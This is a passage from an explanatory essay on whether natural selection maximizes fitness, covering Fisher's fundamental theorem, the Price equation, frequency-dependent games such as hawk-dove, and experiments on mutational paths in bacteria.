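Moran's results are harder to accommodate, but Wright had anticipated part of the problem. In 1942 he stressed that his formula holds only under the assumptions used to derive it. For several loci, one of these is that alleles combine at random across loci. He admitted that selection disturbs this randomness, but thought the effect unimportant in most cases, especially when differences in fitness are slight. Random mating halves any association between loci on different chromosomes each generation, so weak selection can't maintain much of it.

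The two-locus example supports him on this point. If alleles combined at random across the two loci, mean fitness at the equilibrium would be 0.850, while the true value is 0.859. If we reduce every fitness disadvantage to a tenth of its size, so that the fitnesses run from 0.94 to 1, the two figures become 0.9850 and 0.9851. Making selection ten times weaker therefore makes the error almost ninety times smaller. But if a population starts with only AB and ab, its mean fitness still falls at first, from 0.990 to about 0.985, so the approximation becomes good only after some generations of recombination.

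The prediction that average fitness rises is also less reliable near an equilibrium, where the predicted gains are so small that a slight error can reverse their sign. It is less reliable still for loci close together on a chromosome, because recombination seldom separates their alleles and associations between them last. If recombination never separated them, each combination would behave like a single allele and the one-locus result would apply again. The difficult cases are those in which recombination is too common to ignore but too rare to break up associations much faster than selection creates them. The prediction also assumes that selection is weak, which isn't true of selection on the sickle allele.

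Wright offered no such formula for some genes, such as the alleles that prevent self-fertilization in many plants and so determine which plants can mate with each other. He wrote that one can predict the frequencies of these alleles only by calculating them generation by generation. When fitness depends on allele frequencies, mean fitness can also fall even if selection is weak and acts on a single locus.

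## What does Fisher's fundamental theorem prove?

Two years before Wright drew his landscapes, Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which looked like a more general argument for MAX-B. It states that "the rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time" equals "its genetic variance in fitness at that time". By "organism" he meant a whole population. Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean and can't be negative, so the theorem seemed to prove that mean fitness never falls. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system never decreases.

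On this reading, the theorem is false, as the two-locus example above shows. Birch notes that Fisher surely knew of such cases, since he constructed one himself in 1941. Even if mean fitness never fell, that would establish only MAX-B, not MAX-A.

For about forty years, commentators dealt with the counterexamples by adding conditions, such as random mating and no epistasis, or by treating the theorem as an approximation. But Fisher had insisted that it was exact. In *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, George Price (1972) wrote that how Fisher derived the theorem and what he meant by it had "long been a mystery". Price concluded that Fisher had been describing only part of the change in mean fitness. Few population geneticists took notice until Warren Ewens published a full proof and explanation in 1989.

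Most specialists now accept that the theorem is true in Price's sense. *What was Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* defends it, provided readers use Fisher's terms strictly as he defined them. But Crow (2002) argued in *Here's to Fisher, additive genetic variance, and the fundamental theorem* that Fisher's statement is not exact and is therefore not a theorem, though it conveys a lot of evolutionary meaning in one sentence.

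### Average effects and the partial change

Fisher's definitions start from the average effect of an allele, a single number for what a copy of it contributes to fitness. Let $w_{ij}$ be the fitness of a genotype with alleles $i$ and $j$, and $P_{ij}$ its frequency. We approximate each fitness by adding a number for each allele, $\beta_i + \beta_j$, and choose the numbers that make the total squared error as small as possible:

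$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(w_{ij} - \beta_i - \beta_j)^2$$

This is the method of least squares, which statisticians also use to fit a straight line to points on a graph. The resulting $\beta_i$ are the average effects. The variance of the fitted values $\beta_i + \beta_j$ is the additive genetic variance, $\sigma_A^2$, which is what Fisher meant by "genetic variance".

With the sickle-cell fitnesses from the previous section (0.85, 1 and 0 for people with no, one and two sickle alleles), if the sickle allele's frequency is 5%, its average effect is 0.519 and that of the ordinary allele is 0.426. The fitted fitnesses are 0.853, 0.945 and 1.038. The last is far above the actual fitness of 0 for people with sickle-cell disease, but they make up only one newborn in 400, so the error has little weight in the fit. The additive variance is 0.0008, about a fifth of the total variance in fitness.

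At the equilibrium frequency of 13%, both alleles have the same average effect, so the additive variance is zero. The total variance is more than four times what it was at 5%, because there are more carriers and more people with the disease, but none of it changes allele frequencies.

The errors cancel out on average, so mean fitness is $2\sum_i p_i\beta_i$. Now suppose that the allele frequencies change from $p_i$ to $p_i'$ in one generation while the average effects keep their old values. The change in mean fitness would be

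$$\Delta_F\bar{w} = 2\sum_i (p_i' - p_i)\,\beta_i$$

Birch calls this the Fisherian partial change. For separate generations, the theorem is

$$\Delta_F\bar{w} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar{w}}$$

Fisher worked in continuous time, where there is no division by mean fitness. He allowed any number of loci, any pattern of epistasis and any mating system.

With the sickle allele at 5%, the partial change is 0.00094 and the actual rise in mean fitness is 0.00091. They differ because the average effects shift slightly as the allele spreads. In the two-locus example, the allele frequencies don't change, so the partial change is zero. The theorem holds there too, but mean fitness drops by 0.015 in the first generation, all of it from the part of the change that Fisher left out.

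### The Price equation and a population of cooperators

Price also devised a more general way of dividing up evolutionary change, which biologists now call the Price equation. For any measurable trait $z$,

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance in the first term is positive if individuals with higher values of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In the second term, $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent's trait and the average of its offspring's, and E is the average over all parents. Bourrat (2020) points out in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection* that the equation is true by definition. It therefore predicts nothing without facts about fitness and inheritance.

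If the trait is fitness itself, the first term becomes the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, because the covariance of anything with itself is its variance. This is exactly Fisher's partial change for asexual organisms, but for sexual ones only the additive part of the variance counts.

Suppose that asexual organisms either cooperate or defect, and that $x$ is the share of cooperators. Cooperators have fitness $1 + 2x$ and defectors $1.5 + 2x$, so everyone does better among cooperators, but cooperating lowers an organism's own fitness by 0.5. The population starts with equal numbers of both.

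| | Share of cooperators | Fitness of cooperators | Fitness of defectors | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0.500 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| New shares, old fitnesses | 0.444 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.278 |
| Second generation | 0.444 | 1.889 | 2.389 | 2.167 |

The middle row describes a hypothetical population. Its mean fitness is 0.028 higher than the first row's. This is the partial change, and it equals the variance of 0.0625 divided by the mean of 2.25. But there are now fewer cooperators to benefit from, so each type's fitness falls by 0.111. Overall, mean fitness falls by 0.083.

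The decline continues until nearly everyone defects and mean fitness is close to 1.5, compared with 3 in a population of cooperators. The partial change is positive in every generation of the decline.

### A law about one force

The distinction between partial and total change explains some of Fisher's remarks that had seemed to contradict his theorem. Wright treated mean fitness much as a physicist treats a potential function, a quantity whose slope determines which way a system moves. Fisher replied that he had "never, indeed, written about" mean fitness in this way. He thought such a function exists only in the restricted cases Wright chose to study and isn't a general property of natural populations.

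The theorem isolates the immediate effect of selection. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, compares this to treating gravity as a separate force, although a falling body's path also depends on friction and where it started. Frank concludes that the theorem was never meant as a forecast. Wright, by contrast, modelled how populations change over time, and his long quarrel with Fisher was mainly about the role of chance in those changes.

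Fisher also claimed that what he called "deterioration of the environment" must offset any gain in mean fitness from selection, a point readers mostly overlooked. He measured fitness as a rate of growth, and no population can grow or shrink for very long, so mean fitness must usually stay close to zero. Much of the deterioration is competition from rivals that have also improved. Frank describes the balance as an approximate conservation law.

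If this is right, the total change in mean fitness is a poor measure of how much selection is happening. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, simulates a population of fixed size. The partial change in mean fitness in the first generation is +0.0114, but crowding and changes in the mix of genotypes cancel it exactly, so the total change is zero. The fitter allele still spreads as fast as it would if the population could grow.

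But then the partial change doesn't show that the population has improved by any lasting standard either. Price had hoped for a theorem about increase on a fixed scale, and he called the "shifting standard of 'fitness'" a grave defect. Grafen answers that no such scale exists in biology, because a new competitor or a mutation in a pathogen changes what counts as good design. He may well be right, but then the theorem can't show that selection optimizes under definitions that require a fixed score. In a cycle like the earlier one from A to B to C and back to A, the partial change would be positive at every stage if selection drove every stage.

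Grafen thinks that the theorem's real achievement is its definition of fitness for populations with individuals of different ages. Fisher gave each age class a reproductive value, which measures how much its members are expected to contribute to future generations. Suppose that a bird's age class has a value of 2, and that its chance of surviving the year contributes 1 and its expected offspring contribute 1.2. Its fitness is the proportional gain over its class's value, which is (2.2 − 2)/2, or 0.1. This definition specifies how to weigh survival against breeding, which a count of offspring doesn't.

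### Is the frozen part the part that selection causes?

Frank and Grafen identify the partial change with the effect of natural selection. So do Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, who writes that the theorem describes "the optimizing quality of natural selection". If they are right, MAX-B is at least true of the direction in which selection pushes, whatever else happens to the population. Ewens and Birch reject the identification. (Whether selection is a cause at all is a separate dispute.) The argument for it is roughly this:

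1. Selection acts by changing allele frequencies.
2. The way alleles combine into genotypes also affects mean fitness, but this is not selection's doing.
3. Changes in the fitness of a given genotype are not selection's doing either.
4. The partial change leaves out both of these, so it is the part due to selection.
5. The partial change is never negative, so selection always pushes mean fitness upward.

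Grafen's numerical example supports the claim about combinations. Three genotypes at a locus have fitnesses 1.2, 1 and 0.9 and initially make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population. In one generation, mean fitness rises by 0.0074 if the organisms mate at random and by 0.0220 if they self-fertilize. The parents and their fitnesses are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the mating system. The partial change is 0.0114 in both cases.

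Grafen also considers a trait such as height, with the same three values, in a population where all genotypes are equally fit. Its average would fall by 0.004 under random mating and rise by 0.010 under self-fertilization, even without selection. Some of the change that Fisher left out is therefore not due to selection.

Selection can still cause some of the non-additive change in mean fitness. From the second generation onward, random mating alone would no longer change average height, but a small non-additive change in mean fitness remains, about 1% of the partial change. Grafen himself attributes it to changes in allele frequency caused by selection. The share is larger when selection is strong. With the sickle allele at 30%, the partial change is +0.0191 and the non-additive change is −0.0028. If all genotypes in that population were equally fit, random mating wouldn't change anything,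 so the non-additive change exists only because of selection.

Birch's objection also applies to changes in the fitness of genotypes. Selection changes allele frequencies, which often changes average effects, and the partial change leaves out the result. In the population of cooperators, nothing changes except the shares of the two types, and only selection changes those. It's hard to see what besides selection could have caused the loss of 0.111.

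Grafen replies that this loss comes after selection has already acted. Natural selection has no foresight, so a measure of its immediate effect shouldn't include its later consequences. Frank likewise grants that selection changes the standard by which Fisher measured fitness, and counts this change as an indirect effect.

The appeal to timing is less convincing in continuous time, which was Fisher's own setting. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, writes the rate of change of mean fitness for asexual types as

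$$\frac{d\bar{f}}{dt} = \sum_i \dot{p}_i f_i + \sum_i p_i \dot{f}_i$$

where $f_i$ is the growth rate of type $i$ and a dot means a rate of change. The first sum is the variance in fitness, and the second is what Fisher left out. Both are rates at the same instant. If we treat the cooperators' and defectors' fitnesses as growth rates, the first sum is +0.0625 and the second is −0.25 at the start, and the loss remains four times the gain however short an interval we consider.

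Bourrat's terms describe this better. He calls the partial change the direct effect of selection and counts the harm selection does by changing the population among its indirect effects. The direct effect is never negative, but the sum of the direct and indirect effects can be.

Ewens interprets the partial change without mentioning causes. We can calculate it without knowing who mates with whom, whereas the total change depends on the mating system. Grafen's figure of 0.0114 for the partial change under both mating systems fits Ewens's interpretation just as well as Grafen's own.

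### A constant environment

In 2008 the philosopher Samir Okasha built on a suggestion of Price's and proposed that the partial change is the change selection would cause in a constant environment. This works only if "environment" is defined very broadly. In the two-locus example, the climate, the food supply and the fitness of every genotype stay the same, yet mean fitness falls. Okasha must say that the environment has changed because the alleles now occur in different combinations. Price found this use of the word unnatural. Okasha replies that it makes sense when applied to a single allele, whose surroundings include all the other genes in the body.

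Birch accepts the broad definition for the sake of argument but objects that the resulting principle is empty. Selection changes the genetic environment whenever dominance (a heterozygote's fitness not being midway between those of the homozygotes), epistasis or frequency dependence affects average effects, so it can't act in a constant one. The principle therefore reduces to the claim that MAX-B holds when these complications are absent, which biologists already knew.

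This is a strong objection to the principle as a guide to how populations evolve. It is a weaker objection to the calculation, since physicists also work out what one force would do alone in circumstances where it never acts alone. Birch agrees that the theorem may be mathematically valuable, but objects that it doesn't give biologists a maximization principle.

Bourrat tries to make the environment nearly constant by considering very many local populations with little migration between them. An allele then occurs in many different genetic and social environments, and its average effect across them should change little in the short run, even if its effect in each place changes quickly. But this works only if the local changes roughly cancel out. If defectors were gaining everywhere at once, the average environment would deteriorate too.

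Gardner defends the theorem on different grounds. Where selfish individuals outreproduce their neighbours, he says, the idea that individuals strive to maximize their own fitness correctly predicts that selfishness will spread, even though average fitness falls. In his view, population geneticists refuted only the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species. This defence moves the claim from the top row of Birch's table to the bottom one, which the theorem alone doesn't establish. Grafen explicitly distinguishes showing that selection improves fitness from showing that organisms act as if they were maximizing it. The latter is the aim of his separate project, Formal Darwinism. Gardner adds that when relatives interact, the theorem stays true but no longer implies that individuals will seem designed to maximize their own fitness. He restates it for inclusive fitness to cover those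 cases.

### Speed of change and the choice of question

Baez gives the variance a meaning that doesn't require holding anything constant. He measures how fast the mixture of types is changing, using a formula from information theory:

$$\text{speed}^2 = \sum_i \frac{\dot{p}_i^2}{p_i} = \text{variance in fitness}$$

Dividing by $p_i$ gives a change more weight when the type is rare. At the start of the cooperator example, each share changes at a rate of 0.125, so the squared speed is 2 × 0.125²/0.5, or 0.0625, which equals the variance. The result holds no matter how the fitnesses depend on the numbers of each type. Baez concludes that variance in fitness brings change but may not bring progress.

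The result is so general that it is weak evidence of optimization. Baez points out that his model covers any system of positive quantities whose rates of change depend only on their current values. His equation would therefore hold for the concentrations of chemicals in a flask, whether or not their reactions improved anything.

Frank's 2026 paper traces both Fisher's theorem and the Price equation to the ordinary rule for the change in a product:

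$$\Delta(bx) = b\,\Delta x + x'\,\Delta b$$

where $x'$ is the new value of $x$. For Fisher, $x$ stands for the allele frequencies and $b$ for their average effects. Economists use the same division to study wage gaps, with education as $x$ and the extra pay that goes with it as $b$. The algebra doesn't establish what caused what. A causal reading begins when someone chooses what to hold constant, and Frank thinks there is "no resolution" between people who find Fisher's choice illuminating and those who find it misleading. Economists often care most about the second term, because a difference in what two groups earn for the same education may be a sign of discrimination. Anyone who wants to know how the population of cooperators will fare needs the second term too.

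## What happens when fitness depends on what others do?

In the population of cooperators, each type's fitness rose and fell with the share of cooperators. Biologists call this frequency dependence. *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution* (2013) describes it as a feedback loop, because selection changes the population, which in turn changes selection. According to *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025), almost all ecological interactions work this way, so the constant fitnesses behind Wright's formula would be the special case.

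The standard model is the replicator equation. It describes a large asexual population in which type $i$ has share $x_i$ and growth rate $f_i$, and each growth rate may depend on all the shares:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}), \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

A type's share grows in proportion to its current size and to the gap between its fitness and the population's average. This is the continuous-time version of the rule for bacteria. Adding the same amount to every fitness doesn't change the gaps, so we can measure payoffs from any baseline, and some can be negative.

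### Hawks and doves

Suppose pairs of animals meet at random and compete for food worth 4 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its fitness by 6. A dove only threatens, and retreats if its opponent attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning, so each gets (4 − 6)/2 = −1 on average. Two doves each get half the food, worth 2.

| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
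|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

If $h$ is the share of hawks, a hawk gets $4 - 5h$ on average and a dove gets $2 - 2h$. In a population of doves, a rare hawk gets almost 4 while the doves get 2, so hawks spread. Their advantage disappears when $h$ reaches two thirds, where both types get 0.67. The average payoff over the whole population is

$$\bar{f} = 2 - 3h^2$$

so it falls at every stage, from 2 to 0.67, although nothing but selection is acting. This contradicts MAX-B. The end point also contradicts MAX-A, since it is stable but the average would be higher with slightly fewer hawks. If the population instead starts with hawks alone, the average is −1, a rare dove gets 0, and the average rises to 0.67 as doves spread.

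The decline doesn't depend on fighting or on asexual reproduction. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* presents an example from the population geneticist Motoo Kimura with one locus and two alleles, each suited to a different environment. Heterozygotes have fitness 1, and each kind of homozygote does worse as its own allele becomes more common:

$$w_{11} = 1 - s(p - c_1), \qquad w_{22} = 1 - s(q - c_2)$$

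Here $p$ and $q$ are the frequencies of the two alleles. With $s = 0.1$, $c_1 = 0.8$ and $c_2 = 0.2$, selection raises the frequency of the first allele from 65% to a stable 80%, and mean fitness falls from 1.0045 to 1. The loss is tiny, but it occurs at a single locus under random mating, where Wright's formula guarantees that mean fitness rises if fitnesses are constant.

### A best reply

Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, in 1973. It is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it. Let $w(x, y)$ be the payoff to strategy $x$ against strategy $y$. In the form that Van Cleve gives, $x^*$ is an ESS if every other strategy $y$ satisfies one of two conditions:

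$$w(x^*, x^*) > w(y, x^*)$$

$$w(x^*, x^*) = w(y, x^*) \ \text{ and } \ w(x^*, y) > w(y, y)$$

A rare mutant meets almost only residents, so whether it spreads usually depends on the first condition. If mutants and residents do equally well against residents, the outcome depends on their few encounters with mutants.

Neither pure strategy in the hawk-dove game is an ESS, because hawks invade doves and doves invade hawks. But an animal could also play hawk two thirds of the time. Against this mixed strategy, every strategy gets 0.67, so the first condition fails and we need the second. If the mutant plays hawk with probability $q$, then

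$$w(x^*, y) - w(y, y) = 3\left(q - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2$$

which is positive for every other value of $q$. The mixed strategy is therefore an ESS.

An ESS is a best reply, in the sense that no animal could do better while the others continue as they are, but it need not be a good outcome. If every animal played dove, each would get three times as much as at the ESS, but a single hawk would do better still. Once the population reaches the ESS in this game, every strategy does equally well. The ESS persists because any departure from it corrects itself. At 70% hawks, for example, hawks get 0.5 and doves get 0.6, so doves become more common.

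Birch thinks such cases favour MAX-C over MAX-A, provided "best" means best given what others do. He notes that mean fitness is rarely at a maximum in these equilibria and is sometimes at a minimum, as when defectors have replaced all the cooperators. In a sexual species, the existing alleles may also be unable to produce the ESS, so the population cannot reach it until new mutations arise, as in Hammerstein's streetcar comparison.

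### Cycles

In some games the population never settles. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win adds 1 to fitness, a loss subtracts 1 and a tie changes nothing. No pure strategy is an ESS, because mutants playing the strategy that beats it would spread. Under the replicator equation, the shares of the three strategies cycle endlessly around one third each. One player's gain is always another's loss, so mean fitness stays at 0 while the shares keep changing.

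*An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) illustrates the game with Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively's 1996 study of side-blotched lizards in California. Males with orange throats were very aggressive and held large territories. Blue-throated males held smaller ones, and yellow-throated males, which look like females, held none and mated by stealth. Blue males were especially common in 1991, orange males in 1992, yellow males in 1993 and 1994, and blue males again in 1995.

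Sinervo and Lively also recorded how many females lived in each male's home range. In 1993, an orange male had sole access to 1.10 more females for each blue neighbour. In 1992, a yellow male had sole access to 0.23 more for each orange neighbour. Blue males shared access to 0.25 more females for each yellow neighbour. The five years of data cover only one turn of the cycle, with 62 to 127 males each year, so the changes in frequency alone would be weak evidence. The neighbour effects are more convincing because they explain why each colour gave way to the next. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the genetic basis of the three colours and still describes the males as playing this game.

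### Fitness minima and extinction

Selection can also lead a population to the worst position in its neighbourhood. Biologists describe this using invasion fitness, which *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011) defines as the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment the residents create.

Suppose that asexual water fleas differ in size, and let size 0 be the best for eating the most plentiful food. If residents have size $x$, a mutant of size $y$ has the invasion fitness

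$$s_x(y) = (x^2 - y^2) + 2(y - x)^2$$

The first part gives fleas an advantage for being closer to size 0. The second gives them an advantage for differing in size from the residents, because fleas of similar size compete for the same food. The formula is invented, but models of competition often combine these two effects.

| Residents' size | Mutant smaller by 0.1 | Mutant larger by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
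| 1 | +0.21 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| 0 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Smaller mutants keep taking over until the residents reach size 0. Mutants on both sides can then invade, so the residents are at a fitness minimum. Two types on opposite sides, such as 0.1 and −0.1, can each invade a population of the other, so they coexist, and later mutations push them further apart in a process called evolutionary branching. If the 2 in the formula were ½, the population would still evolve to size 0, but it would stay there at a fitness maximum.

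Birch emphasizes that branching points are stable in the sense that nearby populations evolve toward them, but any nearby mutant can invade a population that reaches one. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) point out that branching can increase total numbers, because the diverging types compete less and use resources in complementary ways. In a sexual species, a complete split also requires individuals to choose mates like themselves, because interbreeding would otherwise keep producing intermediate forms.

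Natural selection can also drive a population to extinction. Suppose conditions become harsher, and every cooperator and defector leaves 0.6 fewer descendants than before. A population of cooperators would still grow, with 2.4 descendants each. But defectors still leave 0.5 more descendants than cooperators, so they take over. Once nearly everyone defects, each individual leaves only 0.9 descendants, and the population shrinks by about 10% per generation. In nature, survivors often do better as crowding eases, so extinction follows only if defectors can't replace themselves even when uncrowded.

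### A gene that harms its carriers

Alleles can compete within a single organism too. The t-haplotype is a variant of a long stretch of mouse chromosome 17, which mice inherit as a block. Males with one copy make equal numbers of sperm with and without it. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* explains that the t-haplotype works like a poison with an antidote. Sperm that lack it move vigorously but make little progress, so sperm that carry it fertilize most of the eggs.

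*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that when only the father carried the t-haplotype, 89.7% of 175 pups inherited it. When only the mother carried it, 51.8% of 203 pups did, which is consistent with the usual half. No pup had two copies, because such embryos die before birth. *A genetic tool to manipulate litter size* proposes using the t-haplotype to give laboratory mice smaller litters.

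To calculate the effect of this bias alone, suppose that mice mate at random, that males transmit the t-haplotype to 90% of their offspring and females to 50%, and that having one copy does no harm. While the t-haplotype is rare, the number of carriers multiplies by 0.9 + 0.5, or 1.4, per generation. It spreads until two thirds of adults are carriers, and by then a fifth of all embryos have two copies and die. Average survival therefore falls from 1 to 0.8, although the survival rate of each genotype never changes. The t-haplotype spreads because it is favoured in competition among each male's sperm, even though differences in survival among mice select against it.

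Real populations don't match this prediction. *Genomic resources for wild populations of the house mouse* notes that carriers are rare in the wild, so something else must be keeping the t-haplotype rare. Part of the explanation may be how often females mate with several males, which *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* links to the t-haplotype's decline in one wild population. A male carrier has fewer working sperm, so he is probably at a disadvantage when they compete with another male's. The mother's genes may matter too. When both parents in the laboratory crosses were carriers, 78.6% of the pups inherited the t-haplotype, compared with an expected 90.7%.

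### Does selection maximize invasion fitness?

A defender of optimization could reply that selection still maximizes invasion fitness, the growth rate of a rare mutant in a population of residents. A mutant spreads only if its invasion fitness is positive, and at an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) no rare mutant is fitter than the residents.

The difficulty, as Gyllenberg and colleagues explain, is that the residents' score is always zero, for much the same reason that Fisher expected mean fitness to stay close to zero. A successful mutant therefore begins with a positive score, which falls to zero once it has taken over. Among the lizards, each colour scores positively against the one before it, yet after three takeovers the population is back where it started.

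A mutant's score also changes when the residents do. A water flea of size 0.5 scores +1.25 against residents of size 1 but −0.08 against residents of size 0.3. *Disc Game Dynamics* mentions the term fitness "seascape" for a surface that shifts as the population moves over it.

The reply is right that an ESS does maximize invasion fitness in the environment it creates. Gyllenberg and colleagues use this to explain why ecologists' optimization models often work despite ignoring frequency dependence. If ecologists measure the current environment and calculate the best strategy for it, they will often find animals using that strategy. But the same method can't predict how fish will evolve under a new fishing policy, because the environment will change as the fish do.

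To show that evolution has a fixed objective, we would need a score $\phi$ for each type such that a mutant can invade exactly when its $\phi$ is higher than the residents'. Gyllenberg and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity assumptions, only a few patterns rule out such a score. It can't exist if three types beat one another in a circle, as in the earlier cycle from A to B to C. It also can't exist if two types can each keep the other out, or if each can invade the other, as hawks and doves can. A score that merely peaks at the ESS isn't enough, because anyone who has already worked out the ESS can invent one.

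### When a fixed quantity does rise

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996) show in *When Does Evolution Optimize?* that selection optimizes some score exactly when a single number can summarize how good the environment is for every type. The simplest example is competition for one scarce nutrient. Suppose type A needs a concentration of 5 to maintain its numbers and type B needs only 3. A population of B reduces the nutrient to 3, which is too low for A to survive. Each successful invader needs less of the nutrient than its predecessor, so selection minimizes the amount left over. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimization principle, because conditions get worse with every takeover. If the number is instead the population's total density, and crowding harms every type, selection maximizes that density.

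Small changes to a model can mean that selection no longer optimizes a fixed quantity. In the predator-prey model of *Analysis of a functional response with prey-density dependent handling time* (2021), predators evolve to minimize prey density if they convert food into offspring at a constant rate and the populations settle at an equilibrium. If the conversion rate depends on how long a predator spends handling its prey, this principle may hold only locally. If the populations cycle, evolution is no longer an optimization problem. Rohr and Loeuille say it remains unclear which biological situations meet the mathematical conditions for optimization.

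Bratus and colleagues note that mean fitness rises under the replicator equation if both participants in every encounter receive the same payoff. This helps explain why mean fitness rises in Wright's model of selection at one locus. The two alleles in a heterozygote share a body, so they have the same chance of surviving, and each normally goes into half of the eggs or sperm. The t-haplotype breaks this equality because heterozygous male mice pass it to more than half of their offspring.

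*Disc Game Dynamics* describes a wider class, potential games, which are exactly analogous to optimization. In these games, the slopes of a single function give the advantage of switching from one strategy to another. The hawk-dove game has such a function:

$$F(h) = 2h - \tfrac{3}{2}h^2$$

The slope of $F$, $2 - 3h$, is a hawk's payoff minus a dove's. As hawks invade a population of doves, $F$ rises from 0 to 0.67 while the average payoff falls from 2 to 0.67. So a fixed quantity does increase, but it is neither any animal's payoff nor the population's average. We can always construct such a function when there are only two types, because the population can move only back and forth along a line. Its existence is therefore little evidence against Sarkar, who doubts in *Formal Darwinism* that frequency-dependent selection maximizes anything closely related to fitness. Rock-paper-scissors has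 no function like $F$, because the shares of its three types move in a cycle.

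## How good a design can selection reach without foresight?

Biologists say that selection lacks foresight because it favors a mutation only for its effect on its present carriers. Selection may therefore miss the best available design, even if every genotype's fitness stays fixed. Suppose two mutations each lower a bacterium's fitness by 1% alone but raise it by 10% together. Selection tends to remove each mutation when it appears by itself, so the population gets both only if the second happens to arise in a carrier of the first before the first dies out.

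A complex organ can still evolve in small steps if each step is beneficial at the time, and the benefit may be unrelated to the organ's later use. Wong, Baliga and Harvey (2026), in *Comparative Biologists and Aerospace Engineers*, note that flight feathers are older than flight, and that small early wings can be useful in combination with the legs. They also stress that selection works only on the variation a lineage has. Birds descend from four-limbed animals, so their wings are modified forelimbs, and no bird has both wings and arms.

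The left recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box, is the standard example of an awkward inherited layout. It runs down the neck into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart, and comes back up. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. The corresponding nerve in fish takes a direct route behind one of the arteries that serve the gills. As the necks of land animals grew longer and the heart moved further from the head, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each small lengthening did little harm, whereas a shorter route would require the embryo to lay down the nerve or the artery differently. The matching nerve on the right takes the direct route in fewer than one person in a hundred, usually because an artery to the arm has developed abnormally.

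Other alleged design flaws are disputed. In the vertebrate eye, the light-sensitive cells lie behind the nerve fibres that carry their signals, and there is a blind spot where the fibres leave the eye. In the octopus eye, the fibres lie behind the light-sensitive cells and there is no blind spot. But the vertebrate arrangement puts the light-sensitive cells next to the tissue that nourishes them and recycles their pigment, and some vision researchers think that other cells guide light through the layers in front. The blind spot is a disadvantage, but nobody has shown that vertebrates would see better overall with the octopus's arrangement.

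### Which orders of mutation are open?

Anatomy rarely shows which alternatives selection could have reached, but in bacteria biologists can build the alternatives and measure them. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations in a gene for an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Together the five make *E. coli* tens of thousands of times more resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. The team built all 32 combinations of the mutations, measured the resistance of each, and found that resistance rises at every step in only 18 of the 120 orders in which the mutations could occur.

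The table compares an open order with a closed one. The codes name the mutations, and resistance is the concentration of cefotaxime, in micrograms per millilitre, needed to stop growth.

| Open order | Resistance | Closed order | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mutations | 0.088 | No mutations | 0.088 |
| + G238S | 1.4 | + M182T | 0.063 |
| + E104K | 360 | + G238S | 32 |
| + A42G | 2,100 | + E104K | 360 |
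| + M182T | 2,900 | + A42G | 2,900 |
| + g4205a | 4,100 | + g4205a | 4,100 |

The two orders differ only in when M182T occurs. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but less stable, while M182T makes it more stable but slightly less active. M182T therefore multiplies resistance by 23 in bacteria that already have G238S, but it doesn't help bacteria with none of the other mutations. The drop to 0.063 may be measurement error, but even then M182T would bring no gain, so selection wouldn't spread it. Three of the five mutations don't raise resistance when they occur first, which is enough to rule out 72 orders.

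If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, two of the 18 open orders account for half of the expected outcomes. Weinreich and colleagues conclude that protein evolution may be largely repeatable.

Lack of foresight limits the orders in which bacteria can acquire the mutations here, but it doesn't stop them from reaching the best combination. Each of the other 31 combinations can be improved by at least one further mutation, so there is no lower peak where they could get stuck.

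The count also leaves out routes that involve other mutations, genes acquired from other bacteria, or mutations that later reverse. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev (2013) describes how a mutation that later reverses can open a way around a fitness valley. A mutation in a third gene spreads first, which opens an uphill route through changes in the other two genes. Once both changes have spread, the third gene returns to its original state.

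### Hundreds of peaks in one gene

In a much larger experiment, described in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) found a landscape with many peaks. They varied nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. These letters encode three neighbouring amino acids, the units that make up a protein. The team measured the fitness of 261,382 of the 262,144 possible variants in the presence of the drug.

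About 93% of the variants had an enzyme that didn't work. Among the rest and their neighbours, the team found 514 peaks, about as many as there would be if fitness were assigned at random. Only 74 were high, and 408 were less fit than the normal gene. In the classic theoretical models, populations on a landscape like this mostly get stuck on low peaks.

Papkou and colleagues then simulated a million populations, each starting from a random variant and gaining one beneficial mutation at a time until none was left. Of these populations, 76.5% reached a high peak, after fewer than six mutations on average. The result was similar (73.1%) in a more detailed simulation that included chance and competition between mutants.

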